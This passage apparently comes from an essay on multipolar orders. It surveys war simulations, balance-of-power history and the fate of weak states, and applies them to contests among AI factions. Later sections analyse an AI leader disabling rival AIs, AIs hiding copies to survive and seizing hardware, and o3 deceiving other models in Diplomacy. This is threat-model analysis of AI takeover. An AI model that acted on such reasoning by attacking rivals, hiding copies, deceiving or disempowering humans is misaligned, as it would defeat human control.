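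Political scientists were building models of state systems by the 1970s. In *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll put states on a map of hexagons and varied the rules they used to choose wars and allies. In some runs, several states survived until the simulation stopped, while other runs ended in a single empire.

Most of the 200 simulation runs in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) ended with one state. Each run began with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces, and stopped when one state was left or when nobody had fought for 50 rounds. Each province yielded one unit of resources per round. A state attacked the neighbour it was most likely to beat if it thought its chance was better than even, and a state at war with several neighbours divided its resources among them. The winner took one province. If that province held the loser's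 capital, the loser's other provinces became independent.

The model was built to test whether overconfidence is an advantage, so each state misjudged its own strength by a fixed factor. The states that survived were usually overconfident, but not extremely so. Overconfident states were likely to lose more wars than cautious ones, but they also fought more, and a few won several in a row. Luck can concentrate an industry in a similar way, but in the model an early win also made a state more likely to win again.

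States in this model cannot make alliances, but attackers often ended up on the same side because a weak state is the best target for all its neighbours at once. Suppose it has 10 units, and two overconfident neighbours with 8 each attack it. It is stronger than either alone, but it can put only 5 units on each front, so it is weaker on both. Defenders get no such help, because they would have to agree in advance to rescue one another and then keep members from dropping out, and the model gives them no way to do either. Johnson and colleagues accept that defensive alliances could have protected weak states, so leaving them out partly explains how often a single state won.

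### How a small military advantage removed most states

In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, Cederman (2001) used a similar grid earlier but gave conquerors more reason to stop. The model begins with 900 states of one province each. A state normally attacks without provocation only when it has about 2.2 times its neighbour's forces on their shared border. Capitals also collect a smaller share of what distant provinces produce, down to about a fifth. In a sample run, 66 states remained after 500 rounds, and the map had largely settled.

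Cederman then introduced a military innovation that favoured attackers. It reduced the advantage a state needed by a tenth, to about 2, and made battles easier to win. Each state had a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting the innovation in any round, so about half could be expected to have it after 700 rounds. In the first wave of conquest, states that had the innovation surrounded one that did not, and the fighting destroyed that state and one of its neighbours. By round 10,000 only six states were left, all using the innovation. Imitation had removed the early adopters' advantage, as Waltz would expect, but most of the other states had been destroyed by then.

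The second phase lasted 19 times as long as the first, so some of those states might have disappeared even without the innovation. But Cederman had chosen settings that let the map stabilize before the innovation appeared, so the innovation probably caused most of the disappearances.

The decline was also very uneven. Two of the roughly 20 wars in the second phase accounted for about 70 per cent of all the fighting. Real wars vary in size in a similar way. Wars between states from 1820 to 1997 were about 2.6 times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. The model reproduces this pattern, which is some evidence for it, although earthquakes and forest fires follow similar patterns for quite different reasons. If the model is right about this, a long quiet period is poor evidence that a balance will last.

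The six survivors formed a multipolar order. Cederman's earlier article *Emergent Polarity* (1994), on which this model builds, had found that fierce competition could also leave one dominant state. Stronger defences kept more states alive in the later model, but they could also help one state dominate. If strong defences keep nearly every state small, the first one to expand will meet no rival of its own size.

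### China and Europe on a map of hexagons

Neither grid has mountains or seas, so neither can explain why China and Europe turned out differently. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the role of geography by dividing the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500.

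Fertile land gets into more wars, because it is worth more to a neighbour. Suppose that states A and B fight over a hexagon on their border, and that all the land they hold can produce *Y*ᴬ and *Y*ᴮ. In simplified notation, A's chance of winning is

*P(A wins) = Yᴬ / (Yᴬ + Yᴮ) × 1 / (1 + d)*

where *d* measures how far the terrain and climate hinder an army. On easy ground *d* is 0, and a state with 60 units beats one with 40 in 60 per cent of their wars. In rugged country where *d* is 2, the stronger state wins 20 per cent of the wars and the weaker one about 13 per cent, and the remaining two thirds change nothing. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. Wars across the sea are a tenth as likely as wars on land, and a state can use only a third of the resources it holds on the far side of the water.

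Border hexagons can also secede. The risk for each one rises with *d* and with the number of border hexagons the state has, so large states with long frontiers lose the most land. A state covering western Europe would have to annex about 90 hexagons every 250 years to replace those that seceded. A state covering China, which is more compact, would have to annex only about 22.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times and measured unification with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of land, which equals 1 when a single state rules the whole region. China's score passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, around AD 500, and was close to 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2, the score of a region divided among five equal states. Europe's five largest states stayed fairly similar in size, while in China one state soon outgrew the rest.

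The simulation explains China's repeated unification better than it explains Qin's victory. In the basic version, the states that unify China start on the central plain or along the Yangtze. Qin's homeland in the north-west becomes a possible starting point only when the model includes the nearby steppe and the loess, a soft soil that early farmers could work easily. But any state that takes the northern plain, wherever it started, has far more resources than the other regions of China, and they can seldom resist it.

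### What happens without the geography

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then removed the geographical differences separately and together. When they made all land equally fertile but kept the mountains, seas and climate, the results hardly changed. When they removed those obstacles but kept the differences in fertility, China still unified first, because its best land lies close together. Europe followed a few centuries later, under an empire from the east of the continent. The two regions unified at about the same pace only when they removed both. Either the obstacles or the distribution of good land is therefore enough for China to unify first.

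Setting *d* to 0 to remove the obstacles also prevents any hexagon from seceding, because the formula for secession multiplies the risk by *d*. A new state can then appear only if war cuts an old one in two, so it is not surprising that a single empire eventually takes over, even in Europe. A world without barriers might still stay divided if conquered people could rebel.

Starting positions mattered less than one might expect. One set of runs, which also included random political crises, began with the map of AD 250, when Rome dominated Europe and China had split into three kingdoms. Europe gradually lost its lead in unification. When the Roman state collapsed, it never recovered in any run, whereas China reunited after every collapse. In another set, Europe began with an empire the size of Charlemagne's and China with seven separate regions, and China still ended up more unified.

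The model does worse elsewhere. It predicted several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, and pre-Columbian empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, none of which existed. The results came much closer to the historical record when the modellers allowed for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and other factors. These changes are reasonable, but the modellers made them after seeing the errors, which is a reason for some caution about the model's successes too.

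States in this model also never plan, reform or form alliances, because simulating strategy on such a large map would take too much computing power. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that adding strategy would strengthen their results. They argue that Europe had several centres of similar strength that could combine against a conqueror, whereas weaker states in China had little choice but to submit to whoever ruled the north. The success of the coalition of 247 BC against a much stronger Qin suggests that this argument underestimates the ability of weaker Chinese states to resist.

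### How a weak state can buy its survival

Game theorists, by contrast, tend to leave out the map and assume that every state thinks ahead. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a well-known theory of this kind in the 1980s. In their basic model, total resources are fixed, and any state or coalition with more than half can destroy the others and take their resources.

Suppose three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. The total is 300, so winning takes more than 150, and any two states can destroy the third. If the two larger ones threaten the smallest, it can save itself by giving 30 to the largest. The three then hold 150, 100 and 50. The largest has exactly half, so neither it nor the other two combined can win.

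The largest state has good reason to accept. If it helped destroy the smallest, the middle state could not safely let the largest end up with more than 150, because the middle state would be destroyed next. The largest could therefore gain only 30 from the war, and it can get the same 30 without fighting. The middle state would have gained 50 from the war and gets nothing from the peace, but it cannot offer the largest more without risking its own destruction. The smallest state also gives up less this way, since it would have to transfer 50 to bring the middle state up to half.

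All three states survive, as Waltz would expect, but no coalition forms against the strongest. The weakest state survives by making the strongest one stronger, which looks much more like bandwagoning than balancing.

The stalemate is fragile, however. If the largest state grew by 5 per cent in a year and the others by 4 per cent, it would have 157.5 to their combined 156, and it could destroy them. The stalemate also requires that states know one another's strength exactly and that the slightest majority guarantees victory. Under the formula in the hexagon model, by contrast, a state with 51 per cent of the strength would win only 51 per cent of its wars on easy ground.

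If humans held 6 per cent of all usable power and two AI factions held 48 and 46 per cent, the same reasoning suggests that humans could give 2 per cent to the larger faction, bringing it to exactly half. The smaller faction could not safely help it gain a majority, so humans would keep their remaining 4 per cent. But this strategy assumes that the factions cannot merge, as states cannot in Niou and Ordeshook's model. If the factions merged in the way Dai proposed, neither would have to fear the other's majority, and giving up the 2 per cent would not protect humans.

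*Trilateral politics in hierarchy war and state formation* compares models of two and three actors and finds that two-actor models tend to overstate the likelihood of war and understate that of peaceful union. It still finds that war was at least 2.5 times as likely as the prospect of economic gain to bring about political union.

### Whether the winners would turn on one another

In the Forethought essay, Davidson raises an objection to the idea that one bloc could outgrow the world. A majority that can leave everyone else behind contains a smaller majority that could do the same to the rest of the bloc. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If bare majorities keep forming, the group shrinks to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might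 prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

Foresight would not necessarily prevent the first split, though. Suppose everyone cares more about staying in the group than about getting a larger share. A group of two is safe because neither member has a majority. A group of three is unsafe because two members can discard the third. A group of four is safe because it takes three members to discard the fourth, and they would then be in an unsafe group. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe. Sixty-four of the original hundred could therefore discard the other 36 without starting a chain. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed games of this kind in 2008.

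These numbers hold only if shares are exactly equal. If the shares differ even slightly, the larger member of a pair can discard the smaller, and the safe sizes become 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. In a group of 64 that seemed safe, 63 members could then discard the other one. Real members who could not measure their shares precisely would have trouble telling which groups were safe.

Davidson gives four reasons why the objection may fail. The members of a bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, and doubt that any part of the bloc would later unite around an ideology that excluded the rest. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. Or the bloc might be one country, whose government could stop half of its economy from abandoning the other half. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

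The objection barely applies to an AI faction made up of copies with the same goals, since no group of copies would gain by discarding the others. It matters much more for an alliance of different factions, or for humans who help one faction win. Qin, for example, later conquered the states that had helped it against Qi.

### Language models in a seven-power contest

In June 2025 the media company Every published an experiment in which language models played the European powers in Diplomacy, a board game set before the First World War. The seven players negotiate in private, then move simultaneously, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its partners.

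In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, and o3 organised a coalition to stop it. It persuaded Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Balancing against the leader helped another player win, much as the defeat of Qi helped Qin. The evidence is limited, because these models are old by 2026 standards and the game rewards players for pursuing sole victory. But it does show that AIs can form a coalition against a leader even when they can't trust one another afterwards.

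### Which assumptions produce a hegemon

The models differ most in what can happen after a conquest and in how far states can plan.

| Model | Can conquered land become independent again? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 overconfident or cautious states on a plain grid | Only if a capital falls or land is cut off | One state |
| 900 states, with distance reducing revenue | Only if a capital falls or land is cut off | Six states in the sample run |
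| Hexagon map, China | Yes | Close to one state |
| Hexagon map, Europe | Yes | Several medium-sized states |
| Hexagon map without obstacles | Only if land is cut off | One dominant state in each region |
| Three states that plan ahead | No | All three survive |

A system in which states can disappear but are hardly ever replaced will drift towards a single state, even if conquest is rare. Suppose there are five powers, and in each century there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them disappears. If nothing replaces them, one will be left after 20 centuries on average. If new powers appear about as often as old ones disappear, the number can rise and fall indefinitely. Some modellers have therefore included collapse in their models. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulates 3,000 years of Old World history, lets states break up into new ones as well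 as annex land and form confederations.

The revival of conquered states is not always enough to preserve a multipolar balance, however. Simulated China unified even though its provinces could secede, because secession did not outpace the gains of a conqueror that grew stronger with each victory. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, three states survive without revival, by foresight alone.

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica model societies that compete through conflict and find a tendency towards hegemony when outsiders have little influence. That fits Dehio's view that Europe's balance depended on help from outside the continent. In one of their examples, the hegemon taxes its subjects too heavily and overpays its officials. The challengers most likely to overthrow it are fanatical bands that seek power and ignore the need to reward their members.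 Copies of an AI that work without pay would fit that description better than most human groups do.

A contest among AI factions would resemble the models that end in one winner in several ways. Distance and terrain would hinder attacks much less, and no outside power would be left to intervene. A faction could also grow without conquering anyone, as in the RAND model of compounding leads, whereas the leader in these simulations pulls ahead mainly by taking land. But the factions could plan and negotiate, which most of the simulated states cannot do, and a defeated faction could return from a hidden copy. A victor would have reason to search for such copies and control any hardware that could run them. If it succeeded, the contest would more closely resemble the models in which the number of powers can only fall.

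## How long multipolar orders last, and whether AI would shorten them

In most of the simulations, a round does not represent any particular number of years, so they cannot show how long a balance among AI factions might last. Real state systems are a better starting point, although historians disagree about when many of them began and ended.

### What happened outside modern Europe

In 2003 a group of political scientists and historians met at Dartmouth College to test balance-of-power theory on evidence from outside modern Europe. In 2007 they published a joint article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues), and eight case studies in a volume edited by Kaufman and colleagues. The studies cover the Middle East in the time of the Assyrian Empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, China's Warring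 States, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

Kaufman and colleagues report that these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". Judging by outcomes alone, they would have had to reject the theory, so they also asked whether states had tried to balance, by forming alliances, arming or copying the leader, and whether something else had overwhelmed their efforts.

Some of the obstacles they discuss also helped Qin, such as the temptation to leave the fighting to others. Another obstacle is that copying a leader's reforms usually means taking offices or privileges from powerful people at home, who resist. Better methods of administration and communication let an empire govern more territory, and Kaufman and colleagues expect a system to change quickly once a ruler has them. But a growing empire also meets new peoples, who may form states to oppose it, and conquered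 people with strong local loyalties rebel more often.

Geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Mediterranean made Rome's expansion easier. Mountainous Greece stayed divided, while the Medes united mountainous Iran. These cases fit poorly with the hexagon model, in which terrain largely explains why Europe stayed divided, although a sea that protects people in one century may well expose them in another as ships improve.

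*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) is a response to the joint article. A common objection to the survey is that it applies the theory beyond its scope. Scholars developed the theory for a society of territorial states that knew about the balance of power and mostly approved of it. The historians Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight held that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because the idea did not exist there. On this view, the failure of tribes and city-states to stop Assyria is weak evidence of what modern states would do.

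Kaufman and colleagues could answer that Waltz himself made the theory universal when he wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". The survey's evidence would not count against a narrower theory, but that theory would give little guidance about AI factions, which differ from modern European states at least as much as the Assyrians did.

A defender of Waltz could also say that the survey stops following its cases too early, because hegemonies fall. Babylonia and Media destroyed Assyria by 609 BC and then shared the region with Lydia and Egypt, but Persia conquered all four between about 550 and 525 BC. The record therefore includes shifts from hegemony to balance and back, and a theory that sets no deadline for the return of balance can accommodate both. Nexon thought that a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might survive the evidence,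 but that realists would do better to study competition for power more broadly.

The fall of a hegemon may not produce a balance of power. *After Polarity* (Kopalyan, 2014) examines what follows unipolarity, including possible nonpolarity, in which no state is strong enough to count as a great power.

### How long seven orders lasted

Some of the best-documented short-lived orders had exactly three great powers. Motin (2024) dates three of them in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, including that of Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, the kingdoms that emerged from Alexander the Great's conquests. The table adds four other systems.

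| Order | Start | End | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near East after Assyria | 609 BC | 539 BC | 70 | Persia conquered Media, Lydia and Babylonia |
| Ancient China | 656 BC | 221 BC | 435 | Qin conquered the other states |
| Hellenistic kingdoms | 281 BC | 202 BC | 79 | Egypt collapsed, its rivals attacked it, and Rome intervened |
| China's Three Kingdoms | AD 214 | AD 264 | 50 | Wei conquered Shu |
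| China's late Northern and Southern Dynasties | AD 535 | AD 577 | 42 | Northern Zhou conquered Northern Qi |
| Italy's five powers | 1454 | 1494 | 40 | France invaded, and Spain later dominated |
| Modern Europe | 1495 | 1945 | 450 | The United States and the Soviet Union displaced the older powers |

The average is about 167 years, but the median is only 70, because two very long orders raise the average.

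Almost every figure in the table depends on a disputed date. Hui starts the Chinese system in 656 BC, when Qi's alliance against Chu led to the first war that involved most of the major powers. Other historians start it in 770 BC, which makes it 549 years long. Counting only from the break-up of Jin in 453 BC, it lasted 232 years. Hui's comparison ends the European system in 1815, after 320 years, although several great powers remained. Italy's order lasted 105 years if it ended not with the French invasion but in 1559, when Spain had secured its control.

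The choice of cases matters as much. Motin's orders end when the number of great powers falls from three to two, whereas the Chinese system counts as one order for 435 years even though the number of leading states changed several times. Two of Motin's orders would last 66 and 54 years if they ended only with unification, because the southern kingdom of Wu survived until AD 280 and the southern state of Chen until 589.

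Motin also leaves out several three-power systems that lasted only a few years, such as Hawaii's from 1784 to 1795, because they offer too little to analyse. These omissions make balances look more durable than they are. By Motin's count, Kopalyan identified eight other three-power systems, but Kopalyan's definition of a great power includes political influence and ideas as well as armed force. Motin accepts none of the eight because he defines great powers by their military strength.

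The table is therefore better evidence of a range, from a few decades to several centuries, than of a typical length. It also doesn't show how quickly an order can end. The balance among the three Hellenistic kingdoms had lasted more than 70 years, but it ended about five years after a major rebellion broke out in Egypt in 207 BC. Egypt had been the strongest of the three for most of the period, with a navy larger than either rival's. Its king died three years after the rebellion began. Macedon and the Seleucids secretly agreed in 203 to divide Egypt's territories, and attacked the next year. Neither could let the other take everything, so each had reason to join in even if it would have preferred the old balance.

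### Counting contests instead of years

An order among AI factions could pass through the same stages much faster. One way to allow for this is to count contests rather than years. Hui counts 256 wars involving at least one great power in ancient China over 435 years, or about one every 1.7 years.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a contest. Motin counts only "central wars", which involved most of the great powers and could have destroyed one of them. The Hellenistic order had four in 79 years, the Three Kingdoms three in 50, and the last of the three orders two in 42. That is one every 17 to 21 years. On this stricter count, a three-power order ended after a handful of contests rather than hundreds.

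If AI shortened the time between contests, multipolar orders would last fewer years, but some of that time goes to work that AI can speed up only a little. Planning, software research, cyber operations and negotiation consist mostly of thinking and communicating, which an AI could do many times faster than people. But construction, energy supply and transport involve physical delays. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, a container ship needs two weeks or more to cross the Pacific, and a factory takes about three months to make an advanced chip. Better planning and robots could reduce some of these delays, but by much less than AI could speed up thinking.

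Suppose that half of China's 435 years went to thinking and communicating and half to physical work, and that the order still takes 256 contests to end. If AI makes the first half 100 times faster and the second no faster, the contests take about 220 years. If it also doubles the speed of physical work, they take about 111 years, and if it makes physical work ten times faster, about 24. In each case, physical work takes up almost all of the remaining time. If the contests were fought only with software and required no physical work, all 256 could be over in little more than two years.

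AI could also reduce the number of contests it takes for one state to dominate. Many of China's wars only moved a border or won a few cities. A cyberattack that completely disabled a rival would achieve more in one contest than most of those armies did in decades of fighting.

Defenders would speed up as well. The Italian powers took about six months to form a league after Charles VIII crossed the Alps, and AI factions might form one in an afternoon if they could trust what they were told. If every step sped up by the same factor, the same side would win sooner. The winner could change only if some steps sped up more than others.

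### Lag, attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of exactly this kind of race. It begins with two AIs. The first to appear, the leader, would like to disable the second, the follower, before the follower can protect itself. Let *A* be the time needed to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time needed to set up a defence, and *L* the follower's lag, meaning how much later it starts to develop. One AI prevails if

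*A < L + D*

In this model, an attack permanently disables any rival that has not completed a defence, and a completed defence stops every attack. The follower must make up its lag and prepare its defence, so the leader has an advantage even when attacking and defending take equally long. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with no lag. The leader also wins if the lag is longer than the time an attack takes, however quick the defence is.

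After their creation, both AIs also need time to develop before they can act on their own and attack or defend. If this takes both equally long, it drops out of the inequality. Bostrom thought the pace of progress within this period mattered. In his example, an AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start then becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival starts driving most of its own improvement. The model leaves out this difference in capability, because in it an attack's success depends only on timing, however much stronger the attacker is.

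Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each an average and a spread, and work out two cases. They don't state a unit for the times, but days are a natural reading.

| Case | Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Probability that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Close to 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

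In the first case, the follower is protected on day 63 on average, and the attack is ready on day 6. In the second, the follower is protected on day 18 and the attack is ready on day 30. The standard deviations in the second case are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, which combine to about 4.4 days. The attacker would have to gain 12 days, or about 2.75 standard deviations, which happens about three times in a thousand.

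These probabilities look precise mainly because the spreads are narrow. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times in the second case were 10 instead of 3, the probability would rise from 0.3 to about 20 per cent. That case therefore offers little comfort if an attack might take anywhere from a week to two months. The first case is much less sensitive to the spreads, because the leader has 57 days to spare.

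The model also shows why speed could favour the leader even if it helped attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that in the second case AI makes both attack and defence ten times faster but leaves the lag at 15 days. The attack then takes 3 days, while the follower needs 15.3, so the leader wins. Any speed-up of more than 1.8 times would reverse the average result. A balance would be safe from this effect only if lags shrank too. Today's developers are mostly weeks or months apart, which would be a very long lag compared with an attack that took days.

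A follower with a long lag cannot save itself by defending faster. In the first case, the attack comes 54 days before the follower can begin a defence, so only defences that people or older AIs had already built could protect it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building such defences in advance by automatically finding and repairing software flaws. This would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower humans, so it is useful whichever outcome one expects.

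### Whether attack is easier than defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as both invest more.

Suppose a system has ten flaws that are equally hard to find. Each side finds some of them at random, the defender repairs what it finds, and the attacker needs just one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each finds five, it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, because the defender can stop it only by finding the same five. If each finds nine, the success rate is again 90 per cent, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, and the defender gains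 little until it has found nearly all the flaws.

In real software, some flaws are easier to find than others. If both sides find the easiest ones first, a defender who searches as hard as the attacker is protected much sooner than if all flaws were equally hard to find. But repairs have to reach every machine, and new software brings new flaws. The balance between attack and defense could therefore differ between systems, and a faction that kept rewriting its own software to improve itself might keep giving its rivals new ways to break in.

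### Whether the leader would attack at once

In the simplest version of the model, a leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader weigh its chance of victory against what it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving the follower alone at 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. If failure would leave it with 60, the same as leaving the follower alone, any chance of success is enough.

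Severe consequences for failure may not deter a confident leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a leader that expects a lag of months, expects attack and defence to take days, and puts its chance of victory at 92 per cent or more. It would attack in every version of this example. Sanctions and retaliation matter mostly when the leader doubts that it would win.

But a leader that intends to attack may have reason to wait. In the first case, it could win by attacking at any time between day 6 and day 63. It might use those weeks to study its rival, hide copies of itself or make the attack more reliable, so a peaceful month would be poor evidence that a balance had formed. However, the leader would have to know the follower's lag quite well to wait safely, and an unknown third AI could complete its own defence in the meantime.

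An AI might be certain that six months separate it from a rival but think itself equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is behind, its attack will succeed only if the attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, which is unlikely. If it neglects its own defence, the leader may destroy it first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that this uncertainty makes every AI more inclined to defend.

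Political scientists usually expect secrecy to make conflict more likely, because rivals that know each other's strength can settle on terms that reflect it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs cannot settle, mainly because of the commitment problem, in which neither side can credibly promise to keep a deal. If AIs cannot make binding agreements, hiding one's progress may discourage attacks, but if they can, it would mostly make a deal harder to reach.

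Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the leader has to disable each of them in time and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it would defeat all five 59 per cent of the time, and all ten 35 per cent of the time. But the chances would not be independent if all ten ran the same software, since one flaw could then defeat them all. A leader can also attack its rivals one at a time, as Qin did, and an AI could do the same if the others failed to notice or chose not to help. Adding more developers would shorten the lags, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it would also make it harder for humans to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to detect and disable them.

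In the model, a single contest decides the outcome, and a follower that has completed its defence is safe for good. Real defences go out of date as attackers improve. Suppose that each new generation of AI gives someone a 5 per cent chance of an attack that the others cannot stop in time. The order would then be more likely than not to end within 14 generations. That would take seven years at two generations a year, or about three months at one a week.

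## What happens to the weak when great-power rivalry ends

If one AI faction won, humans would have to accept whatever terms they could still get from the winner. Small states and peoples have often been in that position after one great power defeated another. They usually lost bargaining power quickly, but some lost only trade or aid while others lost most of their land.

### Native nations between France, Britain and the United States

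Adelman and Aron's *From Borderlands to Borders* defines borderlands as zones that rival colonial empires contested. It argues that relations between Native peoples and newcomers were more open there than within the national borders that came later. Before 1763 the Great Lakes region was one such zone. The few French in Canada needed Native hunters for furs and Native warriors against the far more numerous British colonists. In return they gave gunpowder, cloth and tools, and a nation that thought the French were offering too little could trade with the British. But *Great Power Competition for North America* argues that the rivalry also helped to cause a war with Native peoples over settlement.

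British troops took over the French posts from 1760, and in 1763 France gave up its claims to the region. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already stopped most of the gifts and restricted gunpowder sales, because he saw no reason to keep buying friendship. In the spring of 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac besieged Detroit, and within two months Native forces had captured eight British forts. They could not take Detroit, but Britain recalled Amherst and resumed the gifts. In October it also forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, which officials had been planning before the war. The nations had recovered some leverage without a second European power, because war was more expensive for Britain than gifts.

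The settlement line did not hold up as well as the gift-giving. Colonists crossed it, and in 1768 Britain bought a large area south of the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), although the Shawnee and others who hunted there had not agreed to sell.

American independence created a new rivalry. In 1783 Britain ceded the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States without consulting its Native allies, but it kept Detroit and other posts and supplied the nations that resisted the Americans. In 1791 a confederacy of these nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. The Americans defeated it at Fallen Timbers in 1794, and the British garrison nearby, which had orders to avoid a war, shut its gates on the retreating warriors. The next year the confederacy gave up most of what is now Ohio.

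In the War of 1812, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh helped the British capture Detroit, and died in battle a year later. British negotiators demanded a Native territory between the United States and Canada, but later gave this up. The treaty of 1814 obliged the United States only to restore what the Native nations had held in 1811. The Creeks, in the south, had just lost about 23 million acres. They got none of it back, and Britain did not return to war on their behalf. Without British support, the nations of Ohio sold nearly all their remaining land there in 1817. In 1830 Congress authorised the president to move eastern nations beyond the Mississippi. *The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) describes how accommodation with Native people broke down and Americans came to regard them as alien.

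The end of the rivalry was only part of the cause. Ohio's population in the census rose from 45,000 in 1800 to 581,000 in 1820. The French had wanted furs and needed the people who lived on the land as trading partners, but the settlers wanted farmland and could profit from removing them. The change also took longer farther west. Jurss (2017), in *Contested Authority*, finds that in 1825 overlapping Dakota and Ojibwe claims still made it hard for American officials to establish their own. Tran (2020), in *Contact and Dispossession*, a review of a book by the historian David Nichols, emphasises how effectively the Lakes nations resisted. Many Ojibwe, Odawa and Menominee communities never left.

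### Rhodes and Pergamon after Rome defeated Macedon

Rhodes and Pergamon helped Rome defeat the Seleucid king Antiochus III. In 188 BC Rome divided much of his land in Asia Minor between them and withdrew its army, leaving them to watch the region. In *Rome and Rhodes in the Second Century B.C.*, Gruen (1975) calls the next twenty years the peak of Rhodian power. Rhodes avoided a formal alliance with Rome so that every ruler could hope for Rhodian support, as Schweller's kingmaker would.

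When Rome went to war with King Perseus of Macedon in 171 BC, Pergamon fought on the Roman side, while Rhodes later tried to mediate. The Rhodian envoys had not yet addressed the Senate when news came in 168 BC that Perseus had lost the battle of Pydna. The Senate decided that the envoys had come to save him, and a Roman official called for war on Rhodes.

The elder Cato spoke against punishing Rhodes, and *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), by the Roman writer Gellius, preserves part of his speech. Cato accepted that the Rhodians had not wanted Rome to win so completely, and thought many other peoples felt the same. They worried that once the Romans had nobody left to fear, "we would do whatsoever we chose". But Rhodes had never publicly helped Perseus, and Cato asked why Rome should punish the Rhodians for a mere wish.

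Rome did not attack, but it took away the mainland regions it had given Rhodes and made the island of Delos a free port under Athenian control. A Rhodian envoy later told the Senate that his city's harbour dues had fallen from a million drachmas a year to 150,000, though he was pleading for mercy and had reason to exaggerate. Rhodes executed the politicians who had favoured Perseus and begged for the alliance it had once avoided. Rome granted it in about 164 BC, and the Rhodians voted to put up a statue, about 14 metres high, of the Roman people.

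According to the commentary *Polybius Histories*, Rome punished Rhodes for staying neutral. Pergamon's experience suggests that fighting for Rome would not have been enough to keep Rome's favour. Senators suspected Pergamon's king, Eumenes II, of secret dealings with Perseus, and some urged his brother Attalus to ask for a kingdom of his own. When Eumenes sailed to Italy to defend himself, the Senate barred all kings from visiting Rome. It also guaranteed the independence of the Galatians, whom he was trying to control. A Roman envoy then spent ten days in Sardis, one of Eumenes's cities, inviting complaints against him.

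But Pergamon kept its army and most of its territory, and it remained a kingdom until its last ruler left it to Rome in 133 BC. Attalus helped by refusing to split the kingdom. A state could gain by keeping in touch with both Rome and Macedon while they were rivals, but after Pydna Rome treated those contacts as evidence of disloyalty.

### Client states after the Cold War

Pakistan's bargaining power rose and fell with American need. While Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, the US government certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, as American law required before aid could continue. The Soviet army left in 1989, and in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify. Pakistan lost aid worth more than $500 million a year. Large-scale aid returned after September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help with its war in Afghanistan.

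Soviet clients lost more. Cuba had received subsidies that most estimates put at $4–5 billion a year, and its economy shrank by about a third between 1990 and 1993. Mohammad Najibullah's government in Afghanistan depended on Soviet supplies worth roughly $3 billion a year. In September 1991 Moscow and Washington agreed to stop arming both sides in the Afghan war from January 1992, and Najibullah fell that April.

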